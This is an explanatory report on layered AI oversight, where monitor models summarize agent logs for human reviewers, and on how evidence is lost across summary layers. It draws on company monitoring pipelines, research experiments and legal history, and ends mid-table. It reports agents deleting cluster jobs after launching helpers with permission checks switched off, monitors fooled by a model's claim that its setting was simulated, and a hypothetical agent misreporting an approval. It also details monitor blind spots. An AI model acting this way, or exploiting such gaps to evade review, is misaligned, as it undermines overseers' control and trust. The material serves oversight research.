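# How evidence is lost when AI reviewers work from each other's summaries

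## How layered review works and where evidence can be lost

Layered review is a way of overseeing AI systems that produce more activity than people can read. One AI model reads the full original material, called the record, and writes a shorter text about it. The record might be the complete log of what an AI agent did, where an agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, running programs, editing files and sending messages. The next reviewer, usually another model, works mainly from the shorter text and shortens it again, and a person or a stronger model makes the final decision. Each step at which a reviewer replaces what it read with a shorter text is called a summary layer.

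Layered review saves a lot of reading, but whoever makes the decision has seen almost none of the record. Anything a lower layer left out stays missing unless someone goes back to the record to find it.

### Why review comes in layers

The most obvious reason for layered review is volume. In mid-August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the same problem when it searched for tests in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake. The search, which it described in September 2026, covered roughly 481 million transcripts, each the written record of one run. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed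 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. A person who spent one minute on each of these would need about 77 working years.

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time, and a long run with several helper agents can overflow even a large one. Length can cause problems even when the text fits. In one set of tests that Anthropic reported in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, monitoring models caught much less misconduct when long stretches of harmless text surrounded it.

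Human attention is also limited. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats oversight of agents as a question of where to direct that attention. A supervisor can follow one agent closely but not hundreds, and nobody can absorb every detail of a long sequence of decisions, so the interface has to summarize. Anthropic ran short of human attention in spring 2026. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated checks were flagging faulty training environments (the practice tasks from which models learn), and a person had to rule on each flag. Faults arrived faster than staff could filter or fix them, and in April the company froze changes to those environments for about a month.

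### What the companies do now

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gives an outside account of the basic arrangement. A separate model, the monitor, reads transcripts of what a company's internal agents did and flags the suspicious ones. People examine the flagged transcripts, judge whether the behavior is worrying and decide what to do. All of this happens offline, meaning after the agent has acted. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published anything about such monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic.

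In practice there are more stages than that. Anthropic's April report describes two monitors. The first reads only what agents write, including their reasoning, and covers all such output from the most common agent software. The second reads both what the agent received and what it wrote. It samples a quarter of the exchanges in which a common agent took some action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic. A filter then discards 95% of the second monitor's flags, and a tool that summarizes in stages brings about 30 transcript summaries a week to a researcher. Across the whole pipeline, people read about 50 runs a week. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

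Outsiders can't easily tell how much evidence is lost between the first flag and the human reader. To test their monitors, companies write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, and count how many the monitors flag. GovAI objects that Anthropic publishes this figure but not the more important one, the share of attacks that also get past the later filters to a person. The April report does include one test of this kind, in which Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic and the second stage surfaced four. But five is a very small sample, and Anthropic ran no such test on the filter behind its other monitor. It also changes its filters regularly without measuring how many real problems the new version misses.

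The idea of using summaries of summaries for oversight is older than any of these pipelines. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, to test how people might supervise tasks too long for them to check. The model could take only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and the training books averaged over 100,000 words. So it summarized short passages, then batches of those summaries, and so on until it had covered the whole book, shrinking the text five to ten times at each step. Human labelers rated each summary only against the text the model was given, which above the bottom level meant other summaries. They therefore didn't have to read the book, which would have cost more than 50 times as much for each piece of training data. People who had read the whole book gave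 a little over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of six out of seven, but the average fell well short of human work. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the individual steps, because errors from every level ended up in the final text.

### Four places to lose a fact

A fact relevant to the decision can be lost because nobody recorded it, because no reviewer selected the part of the record that contains it, because a summary left it out, or because nobody read it after it reached the top. It helps to distinguish these causes because their remedies differ.

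Reviewers cannot find a fact that nobody recorded, however carefully they read. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, describes how an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of it from the damage. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

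A less complete loss of the same kind lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting that turned off the blocking of dangerous biology requests for outside contractors also turned off the logging of flags, so reviewers never received them. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The transcripts survived, so Anthropic could later run a newer model over them, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

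Selection failures are probably the most familiar, since sampling leaves some material unread. They also happen in searches that aim to be thorough. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 and reported three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, and Anthropic found that set only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. A monitor can also read the right transcript and fail to flag it. Newer monitors that Anthropic tried on the worst of the four incidents would have missed it because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Even when a monitor flags a transcript, a later stage can drop it. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by accident. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the second stage did not surface them, probably because its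 filters favored more serious dangers.

Compression loses evidence from within the selected transcripts. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which small details imply a slow build-up of love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the summarizer leaves it out, and the top-level summary misses a main theme of the book.

Finally, a warning can pass through every layer and then sit unread in a queue or get only a glance. The closest published case involves the training environments that overwhelmed Anthropic's staff. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and that the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Those reviewers did look at something, so the warnings weren't quite unread, but the result was the same. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks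 that human reviewers escalate after receiving them, which would measure how often this step works.

### A run of 400 entries

Suppose an agent spends a night clearing old files from a shared storage system and leaves a log of 400 entries. In entry 212, the agent writes that a colleague approved deleting one folder. In entry 347, it writes that it got this from a note in the task file and never checked with the colleague. One reviewer summarizes the 400 entries in 20 lines, a second summarizes those 20 lines in 3, and a third reaches a verdict from the 3 lines.

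| What drops out, and where | What remains for the next reader | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A deletion, a reported approval, no check | Ask the colleague before closing the case |
| Entry 347, in the cut to 20 lines | A deletion with a colleague's approval | No concern; the doubt survives only in the log |
| Entry 347, in the cut to 3 lines | A storage clean-up with approved deletions | No concern; the doubt survives in the 20 lines |
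| Entry 347, in the verdict | The word "pass" | No concern; the doubt survives in the 3 lines |
| Entry 212, in the cut to 20 lines | A deletion with no confirmed approval | Possible unauthorized deletion; escalate |
| Both entries, in the cut to 20 lines | A storage clean-up | Routine |

Losing entry 347 at any stage produces "no concern", but the stage determines how far back someone would have to go to discover the mistake. If the cut to 20 lines drops the entry, the two later reviewers can pass the run without making any mistakes of their own. Losing entry 212 makes the agent look worse than it was, so omissions do not always favor the agent under review.

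Reviewers could reach any of these verdicts without anyone making anything up. The colleague may well have approved the deletion. An omission leaves out of the summary something in the record that bears on the decision, while an invention adds something the record does not support. Wu and colleagues give an example of invention. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance, but the model, which had only that passage to go on, wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A suspicious reader can find the error by looking up the passage. Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method that a person can trace an isolated fact in the final summary down through the levels to the original text.

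A reader can trace a fact back to the log only if the summary includes it. If entry 347 is left out, nothing in the summary points to it, so a reader will notice the omission only if they have read the log or at least suspect that such an entry exists. Checking each layer against the one directly below does not help much either. Once the 20-line summary lacks the entry, a checker who compares the 3-line summary with it will find the shorter one accurate.

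### The comparison with benefit claims

Public bodies have used a similar process for decades in mass adjudication, where they decide very large numbers of individual claims, such as those for disability or veterans' benefits. Staff read each claimant's file, which is often long, and draft a decision. An official (a judge, at the US veterans' appeals board) then signs it, and may know the file largely through the draft. Quality checkers review a sample of the finished decisions, and dissatisfied claimants appeal. These bodies are useful for studying layered review because they publish how often a higher body found fault with their decisions, and sometimes what the fault was.

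The comparison has a serious weakness, because an agent's log has no reader comparable to the claimant. A claimant knows her own case, so she is the person most likely to notice if the decision overlooks her doctor's letter, and she can appeal. The law also commonly requires the body to give reasons, so she can check whether they mention the letter. The colleague in the example could fill that role for the agent's log, but only if somebody told her that she had supposedly approved a deletion.

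Closing accounts is one kind of bulk decision AI companies make that gives the people affected a strong reason to object. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

In legal terms, a reversal is a higher body's decision to change the outcome, as when a senior reviewer strikes out "no concern" and orders an investigation. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, roughly one in ten for Anthropic's account bans. A remand sends a case back for a new decision without settling the outcome, and is counted separately from a reversal. Fresh review, which lawyers often call *de novo* review, means deciding the case again from the record, without relying on the first decision or its summary. Remanding the storage case achieves little if the lower reviewer opens the same 20 lines again, whereas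 a fresh review starts from the 400 entries and has a real chance of finding entry 347.

There are three main views on how much this matters. The first is that summaries are good enough, because they let reviewers cover far more activity than full reading would, and most of what they omit is irrelevant to the decision. The second, more pessimistic view is that summarizing summaries destroys evidence, because each added layer removes more of the record before it reaches the person who decides. The third, which draws heavily on the experience of public bodies, is that extra review layers certify a file without repairing it, because reviewers who work from the same incomplete text cannot restore missing evidence such as entry 347.

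## The case that reviewing from summaries works

Defenders of reviewing from summaries can argue that without summaries, most runs would go unread, because there are far more logs than people can read. Even a summary that loses a tenth of the relevant facts gives reviewers the other nine-tenths, which they would otherwise miss.

Summaries have advantages beyond reducing how much reviewers have to read. Some kinds of harm consist of many small events that each look innocent, and a reviewer can recognize the harm only by seeing the events together. Long logs are also hard to follow, so a reviewer with a good summary may judge more accurately than one with the whole record.

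### Anthropic's two layers of summaries

Anthropic faced the problem of scattered harm in October 2024, when it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking clicks. The request looks the same in both cases, and only the many other requests around it reveal the click farm.

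The standard tool for catching misuse is a classifier, a model trained to recognize particular kinds of harmful exchange. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains why Anthropic wanted something more. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and a list of low scores does not reveal a click farm. Classifiers also tend to miss harms that nobody thought to train them on. Staff could look for those harms in unflagged traffic, but there is far too much to read, and reading it would intrude on users' privacy.

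Anthropic added a step that summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries. In the first layer, a model reads everything that went into and came out of Claude in one interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed text and images. The model then writes an interaction summary of a few hundred tokens with a set structure, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret to make it harder for attackers to fool the summarizer.

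In the second layer, a model reads hundreds of interaction summaries at once, usually all from the same user. It writes a usage summary that breaks down what the user was doing and analyzes the possible harms. It also cites interactions it considers representative, so that a person can open the originals.

The summarizer's instructions list harm tiers with examples of each, and the model writes a description and assigns a tier. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide what people should look at. The instructions also tell the model to flag plainly harmful use that the examples don't cover. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives even though the instructions didn't mention such purchases.

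A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which handles misuse, then reads the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. Anthropic warns or bans the user only if the review confirms the violation.

That final step is probably the best feature of the design. The reviewer uses the summary to find where to look, but bases the decision to ban someone on the original material. If the summarizer invented an accusation, the reviewer should find out on opening the prompts. Citations lead only to material the summarizer chose to cite, though the random sample partly makes up for this.

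Apart from activity by people Anthropic knew were testing its defenses, the worst misuse the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the company was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity. It gives automated influence operations as another example of misuse that may be visible only in aggregate.

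### How complete the summaries were

The Safeguards team checked the interaction summaries against the original exchanges, using both real traffic and attacks simulated by staff. Raters judged whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (capturing everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Sumers and colleagues counted "Yes" and "Mostly" as good enough for judging harm, which made 96% of the summaries sufficiently accurate and 98% sufficiently complete. The summarizer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than current models.

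These are good results, and the completeness check is especially valuable because the raters had the originals and could see what was missing. But "Mostly" allowed for minor gaps, so the 98% includes summaries that left something out. The raters also gave an overall judgment rather than counting how many relevant facts survived, so the 98% is not a retention rate.

How much the other 2% matters depends on the kind of harm. If a usage summary covers 300 interactions, about six of the interaction summaries it draws on would have serious gaps at that rate. For a click farm this hardly matters, because the other 294 show the same pattern. But if the user did one dangerous thing, and that interaction is among the six, the usage summary may omit it entirely. The method is most reliable for repeated behavior, which is also what Anthropic most needed it for.

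Sumers and colleagues did not measure the usage summaries in the same way. They say these are harder to rate because they contain more abstract conclusions about what a user is doing. They evaluated the summaries while using them and found them "highly reliable indicators" of usage patterns, but gave no percentage. They also compared the harm tiers with the reviewers' eventual judgments, looking at precision (the share of flagged cases that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful cases that the system flagged).

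Reviewers opened the original prompts only after a usage summary made them suspect that something was wrong. If the summary left out the harm, they had no reason to check the prompts. This procedure is good at exposing false alarms but much worse at exposing omissions, so its recall figure could be too high.

### A reader that does better without the full log

In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) used 900 agent runs to test directly whether a summary makes a reader more accurate. Their practical concern was how an organization that adopts a new rule can find which of its agents' stored runs broke it. Having a model reread every run for every new rule gets expensive.

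In their design, one model, the writer, reads each run once and produces a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did and the results. The writer never sees the rules and is told not to judge. A second model, the reader, later gets the ledger and one rule, but not the run. It decides whether the agent broke the rule and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. In the main comparison, Gemma-4-12B, a small model with 12 billion parameters, filled both roles. The researchers also had it check each rule against the full run.

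Hiding the rules from the writer makes this a demanding test, because the writer cannot tailor the ledger to the question and the reader has no earlier verdict to copy.

The runs came in equal numbers from three existing benchmarks. In SHADE-Arena, agents handle tasks such as email, calendars and payments, and in half of the chosen runs the agent had also completed a hidden side task. In τ-bench, agents do customer service for airlines and shops, and in τ²-bench they do it for a telecom company. The typical SHADE-Arena run was about 28,000 tokens long, and the customer-service runs were under 4,000.

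Some rules banned a single action, such as completing a purchase. Others stated the same bans without naming the agent's tools. A third kind required the reader to combine facts, for example by adding up payments or checking whether the user had ever mentioned an email recipient. A script worked out the right answers from the tools' logged results.

The table gives AUC values for the more successful type of ledger, a chronological prose account with a target length of about 1,100 tokens. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen run that broke the rule gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column is for a larger model, with 31 billion parameters.

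| Rules | 12B model, ledger only | 12B model, full run | Ledger significantly better? | 31B model, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single actions | 0.882 | 0.881 | No | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, reworded | 0.891 | 0.836 | No | 0.898 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | Yes | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, single actions | 0.938 | 0.830 | Yes | 0.929 |
| τ-bench, reworded | 0.920 | 0.769 | Yes | 0.829 |
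| τ-bench, combined facts | 0.825 | 0.823 | No | 0.905 |
| τ²-bench, single actions | 0.979 | 0.971 | No | 0.992 |
| τ²-bench, reworded | 0.966 | 0.816 | Yes | 0.969 |

The small model did at least as well with the ledger as with the full run in all eight sets, and significantly better in four. On SHADE-Arena's combined-fact rules, the small model with the ledger also beat the larger model, although most of its improvement over reading the full run came from one rule, about emailing people the user hadn't mentioned. When the researchers chose thresholds to keep false alarms to at most 10%, the small model caught 60% of the violations of the combined-fact rules from ledgers and 6% from full runs.

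Two further tests suggest that the small model does better with less information because it has trouble finding and connecting the relevant facts in a long text. When Nagarajan and colleagues added the full log of actions to the ledger, the model's accuracy fell on SHADE-Arena's combined-fact rules and τ-bench's reworded ones. The ledger also no longer had a significant advantage when the model had to list the relevant actions in the full run before deciding. This fits Anthropic's finding that its monitors missed more misconduct when long harmless passages surrounded it.

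Making that list means rereading the full run for every rule, which takes about 30,000 tokens each time on SHADE-Arena. Checking a ledger takes about 2,100. Checking eight SHADE-Arena rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, including writing the ledger, or about a fifth of the 240,000 needed for rereading. The ledger uses slightly more tokens than rereading for a single rule, but fewer once there are two or more. The savings also depend on the rules arriving one at a time. In a separate test with ten rules for calendar tasks, putting all ten into one request made rereading about as accurate as using ledgers, for about the same number of tokens.

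### What the ledgers missed

Shortening a text does not by itself make it better. On SHADE-Arena's single-action rules, the ledger scored 0.882, while a plain concise summary by the same writer scored 0.743. A general-purpose text compression tool, set to produce text as long as a ledger, did barely better than guessing.

Success seems to depend on whether the text keeps each action together with its recipient, amount or file. The prose ledgers did this for 71% of the 611 actions that Nagarajan and colleagues checked. More rigid ledgers, with seven fixed sections, did so for only 30%. One of these combined ten purchases in a single line and left out the amount that a spending rule depended on.

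The ledgers did worst when the evidence was outside the list of actions. In another 159 runs, where agents operated a computer, the small model scored 0.896 with the full run and only 0.770 with the prose ledger. Most of the text in these runs was file contents and command output, and the ledgers left out evidence contained there. Adding back the agent's most important actions and their results closed about three-quarters of the gap for the fixed-section ledger, but it also brought the text back to almost 15,000 tokens, close to the length of the original run.

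The ledger was also weak on message contents. Full reading beat it by 0.127 for two rules, one against passing on a person's private information and one against transactions or data sharing that the user hadn't requested. Entry 347 in the storage example is this kind of evidence. It is a remark, not an action, so a ledger could record every deletion correctly and still leave it out.

The third failure was that the ledgers often recorded an action by the customer, who can also use tools in τ²-bench, without saying who took it. This omission caused most of the ledger reader's false alarms on a rule about roaming. The larger model read the full runs and made none of these mistakes. In real oversight, an error like this could get an agent blamed for something a person did.

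Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to make the writer leave things out, a serious gap if the goal is to catch agents that hide things. They advise organizations to keep the original runs, because every later check will miss any fact the ledger leaves out. They also want a person to read the original run before making any decision with serious consequences.

### "The one who decides must hear"

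American courts considered a very similar question in the 1930s, in a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what agents there could charge for selling livestock. The law required a "full hearing" first. The agents sued, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

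In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an examiner may take testimony and "competent subordinates" may sift and analyze it. But the official who makes the findings "must consider and appraise the evidence which justifies them". The Court stated the rule as "The one who decides must hear." It sent the case back so that a lower court could find out what the Secretary of Agriculture had actually done.

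The Court also described another arrangement that would have avoided the problem. If the Secretary had assigned the whole job to the Assistant Secretary who had heard the oral argument, and that official had considered the evidence and made the decision himself, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate it. The Court objected to one official hearing the argument while another, who had not heard it, made the findings. In layered review, the equivalent would be to let the model that read the record reach the verdict, which gives up some of the benefit of having a stronger model or a person at the top.

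When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Morgan v. United States* (1938), it knew how the Secretary of Agriculture had arrived at his order. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. The Secretary had "dipped into it from time to time", read the stockyard agents' written arguments and a transcript of the oral argument, and discussed the case with his staff. He then adopted 180 findings that his department had drafted, changing only some of the rates. He testified that the order represented his "own independent reactions" to those findings, a description that also fits anyone who decides from a summary.

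The Court struck the order down mainly because the staff who drafted the findings had also argued the government's side, and the stockyard agents did not see the draft until the order arrived, so they had no chance to point out errors or omissions. The Court was willing to assume that the Secretary understood the evidence well enough, despite how little he had read. It also agreed with the government that courts should not probe an official's mental processes if he has given the hearing the law requires. When the government complained that the ruling contradicted the 1936 decision, the Court replied that it was applying the same rule, since the Secretary had not based the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence.

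The dispute returned to court over the money that the agents had collected above the capped rates, by then more than half a million dollars. The Secretary issued a new order covering the years when they had collected it, and a lower court let the agents question him about how he had reached it. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this questioning was improper, including about how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The Court upheld the new order.

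The 1936 rule survived, but it had become hard to enforce. An official has to consider the evidence, yet the people affected generally can't ask whether he did. In 1938 they gained a right to know the government's case and answer it before the decision, which gives them a chance to catch an omission. AI companies can more easily enforce the rule on their own reviewers, since they can log which parts of the record a model opened before it reached a verdict.

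Most of this evidence concerns a single compression by a writer that had the record. Anthropic's interaction summaries and the ledgers were made this way, and the staff who drafted the Secretary's findings had conducted the case themselves. Anthropic's usage summaries are compressed a second time, but Sumers and colleagues gave no completeness figure for them. Nagarajan and colleagues did not have another model shorten the ledgers, so their results don't show how many of the recipients and amounts would remain after repeated summarizing.

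## The case that summarizing summaries destroys evidence

Critics of layered review object when a reviewer shortens another reviewer's summary without seeing the record, though they can accept that a good summary written from the record is useful. Much of their case is theoretical and older than language models. But in November 2026 an experiment measured how much information a chain of AI-written notes loses, and how much of that loss disappears when each writer can read the full record.

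### Conclusions without their evidence

March and Simon (1993) named this problem "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, a classic of management theory first published in 1958. It happens when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions. Without the evidence, the recipients can't judge those conclusions properly. They can consider whether the sender is usually right, but they have little way of telling whether the sender is right this time.

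In the storage example, a reviewer might shorten the agent's report of an approval to "colleague approved the deletion". The next reader can't tell whether the first reviewer saw a message from the colleague or only the agent's account of one.

Uncertainty absorption differs from ordinary distortion because it doesn't require any change of meaning. Huber (1982), in *Organizational Information Systems*, separates summarizing, which aims to shorten a message and keep its meaning, from modification, which changes the meaning, deliberately or through misunderstanding. Even when a reviewer reaches a sound conclusion and reports it faithfully, the next reader has no way to check it.

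Organizations also benefit from uncertainty absorption. In *The generative potential of Luhmann's theorizing*, Seidl, Lê and Jarzabkowski (2021) explain a later version of the idea by the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in which each decision becomes a fixed starting point for the next. Once a hospital has decided to open a radiology department, the people hiring radiologists can concentrate on the applicants without asking again whether there will be enough patients. Luhmann thought organizations manage very complex tasks this way, by breaking them into a series of decisions that are each simple enough to make.

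Layered review saves effort in the same way, since the third reviewer does not reconsider everything the first one settled. But if the hospital was wrong about demand, it will eventually see an empty waiting room, while a reviewer reading a three-line summary of a storage clean-up gets no such sign of a mistake.

### What later layers cannot recover

Information theory sets a limit on what any later reviewer can do, through a result known as the data processing inequality. Let T be the truth about something the reviewer wants to know, such as whether the colleague approved the deletion. Let R be the record, A a summary written from the record, and B a second summary written only from A. The mutual information between two things, written I(T; R) for the truth and the record, measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Then:

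I(T; B) ≤ I(T; A) ≤ I(T; R)

The first summary can't contain more information about T than the record does, and the second can't contain more than the first. Using a better model for the second summary doesn't change this. To recover something A left out, the second reviewer needs another source, such as the log or the colleague.

The reviewer could also guess. Because agents often misreport approvals, it might add "approval not verified" to its summary and be right. But it would have added the same warning if the agent had checked, so the next reader learns nothing about this run from the warning.

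A summary can keep all the information about T that the record contains, in which case the two sides of the inequality are equal. For a single question known in advance, a few words may be enough. But a summarizer usually doesn't know every question that later readers will need to answer.

The result is also a limit on the information available, and we can infer little from it about how much of that information a particular reader will find. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove a version for systems of AI agents. The best possible decision rule with access to every agent's original report does at least as well as the best rule that sees only a processed version. Real readers can fall far short of the best possible rule, which is how the small model in Nagarajan and colleagues' tests could judge some runs more accurately from a ledger than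 from the full log, even though the log contained everything in the ledger and more.

### How losses add up

Small losses compound from layer to layer. If every layer has the same probability r, called the retention rate, of keeping any relevant fact that reaches it, then a fact survives k layers with probability r^k.

| Retention rate at each layer | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers | After 8 layers |
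|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |

Even if each layer of summaries keeps 95% of the relevant facts, four layers lose almost a fifth of them. The chance of losing needed evidence is higher when a verdict depends on more than one fact. If a reviewer needs both entry 212 and entry 347, and each has a 95% chance of surviving each layer, both survive all four layers only 66% of the time.

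Constant retention is often a bad model, though. The layers may shorten the text by very different amounts. In the storage example, the first reviewer cuts it twentyfold and the second about sevenfold. Facts can also depend on one another. Once a summary omits entry 212, the remark in entry 347 about never having checked with the colleague looks pointless, so the next writer may well drop it too.

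The biggest problem is probably that some facts are much easier to lose than others. Suppose every reviewer keeps the most prominent 90% of the relevant facts, while the other 10% have only an even chance of surviving each layer. The first layer keeps 95% of all the facts, as in the second row of the table. After four layers about 91% are left, compared with 81% under the formula, but only one in 16 of the fragile facts has survived. The average retention rate could therefore be high even when almost all the evidence of one kind has been lost, and that kind might include the agent's admissions of doubt.

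The formula also assumes that later layers add nothing. But a reviewer who opens the log can restore a missing fact or find another in a part that earlier reviewers didn't read.

### Chains, stars and trees

How reviewers are connected matters, as well as the number of layers. Liu and colleagues compare three arrangements in a mathematical model of agents that answer a yes-or-no question and pass on their answers in messages of limited length. They express accuracy as a "bias", which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an agent that is always right. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a bias of 0.8.

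In a chain, each agent passes an answer to the next. Each message multiplies the bias by a fidelity factor, γ, which is 1 for perfect communication and lower when messages lose information. If nobody adds new evidence, an initial bias μ becomes μ × γ^L after L handoffs, which has the same form as the retention formula. With a γ of 0.95, an answer that starts out 90% reliable is about 83% reliable after four handoffs, and in a long enough chain its reliability falls to about 50%. For numerical estimates, each handoff adds a fixed amount to the average squared error, so the error grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

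In a star, every agent reports directly to one central reader, so information is lost in only one message. Liu and colleagues show that a star would be the best arrangement if the central reader could take in everything, but its context window limits how much it can read. A window of 200,000 tokens has room for 400 reports of 500 tokens, and a bigger budget doesn't enlarge it. Averaging more reports also doesn't remove errors that all the agents share, which is a concern when the reviewers are copies of the same model.

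A tree avoids the context window limit by having small groups report to intermediate agents, which combine the reports and pass the results up. Anthropic's usage summaries and Wu and colleagues' book summaries both work this way. A tree can be more accurate than the individual agents at the bottom, because a majority vote cancels out some of their mistakes. But each level also passes its result through another lossy message, so whether the tree is more accurate depends on which effect is stronger.

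For groups of three, one level multiplies a weak bias by:

γ × (ρ + 1.5 × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of agents in the same group, from 0 for independent errors towards 1 for agents that nearly always fail together. If the result is above 1, a deep tree strengthens a weak signal until it settles at a fixed level. If it is 1 or less, the signal fades, and the answer at the top of a deep enough tree is no better than a coin toss.

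The results can be very sensitive to shared errors. With a γ of 0.95 and independent errors, the formulas of Liu and colleagues give a very deep tree an accuracy of 99.8%. With the same γ, accuracy settles at about 86% if ρ is 0.8 and falls to 50% if ρ is 0.9. These levels don't depend on the bottom agents' initial accuracy, unless those agents are merely guessing. So if the bottom agents were right 95% of the time and had a ρ of 0.8, adding many layers would make the system less accurate.

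These figures come from a deliberately simple model, which Liu and colleagues checked mainly in simulations that share its assumptions. They are more useful for showing what affects a tree's accuracy than for predicting how accurate a real tree would be.

Another reason for caution in applying the tree result to oversight is that only one reviewer may have the relevant evidence. Voting helps when many agents have evidence about the same question, as with a click farm that appears in hundreds of interactions. Entry 347 appears once, so if several reviewers divide up the log, only one of them will see it and the others can't vote to confirm it. The entry reaches the top only if it is included in every message on its path up the tree, which makes the tree a chain for that fact. A majority vote could make things worse, because the reviewers who never saw the entry could outvote the one who did.

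### Fifty-six games with hidden rules

The best evidence from actual language models comes from an experiment by a different researcher named Liu. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studies agents that take over each other's unfinished work with only a short note to go on. In most real tasks, nobody can tell whether the writer of a poor note didn't understand the work or understood it but failed to write it down. Liu therefore built 56 small text games, called worlds, whose rules are known to the experimenter but hidden from the agent.

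One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the required dial settings in a code of off, dim, bright and blinking. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has first made one further move. If the agent takes more than three moves, everything stops. The agent has to work out these rules by watching lamps change and games end.

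Each attempt is a "life", which ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that stops the game. A row of five marks shows the agent's progress, so every life gets a score from 0 to 5. Successive lives use different starting situations, so the agent has to learn the rules rather than just copy down a winning sequence of moves.

The notes could be at most 300 characters long, or roughly 50 words, but for every world a designer's note stated all the rules within that limit. With this note, one of the weaker models in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it. So when a chain of agents failed to pass on the rules, it wasn't because the rules couldn't fit.

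Liu then compared two ways of playing eight lives. In the "memory" condition, one agent played all eight and kept everything it had seen. In the "relay" condition, eight agents played one life each. Each agent received only the previous agent's note, played its life, and wrote a new note based on both. Both conditions used the same starting situations in the same order.

All six models did worse in the relay. In lives five to eight, the relay lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from remembering its history, and the two strongest models lost the smallest shares. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached the goal in 74% of those lives with its memory intact and 57% in the relay. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it matched a single agent after two and a half or three lives. The relays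 were still improving at the end, so the notes did carry useful information, but slowly.

### Separating one summary from many

The relay differs from the memory condition in three ways. A new agent takes over each time, the history has to fit into 300 characters, and each note builds on an earlier note. Liu used two more conditions to separate the effects of these differences.

In the first condition, each new agent received the complete record of all the earlier lives and no note. In the second, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read that complete record. The second condition is the important one for layered review because it keeps the short summary but removes the repeated summarizing.

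If M is the average score with memory, F the score with the full record, C the score with notes written from the full record, and R the score in the ordinary relay, the total loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first part is the loss from changing agents, the second is the loss from compressing once, and the third is the loss from compressing repeatedly. The table shows these losses, in marks out of five, for three OpenAI models, each on the ten worlds where it lost the most.

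| Model | Changing agents | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss | Share from repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 82% |
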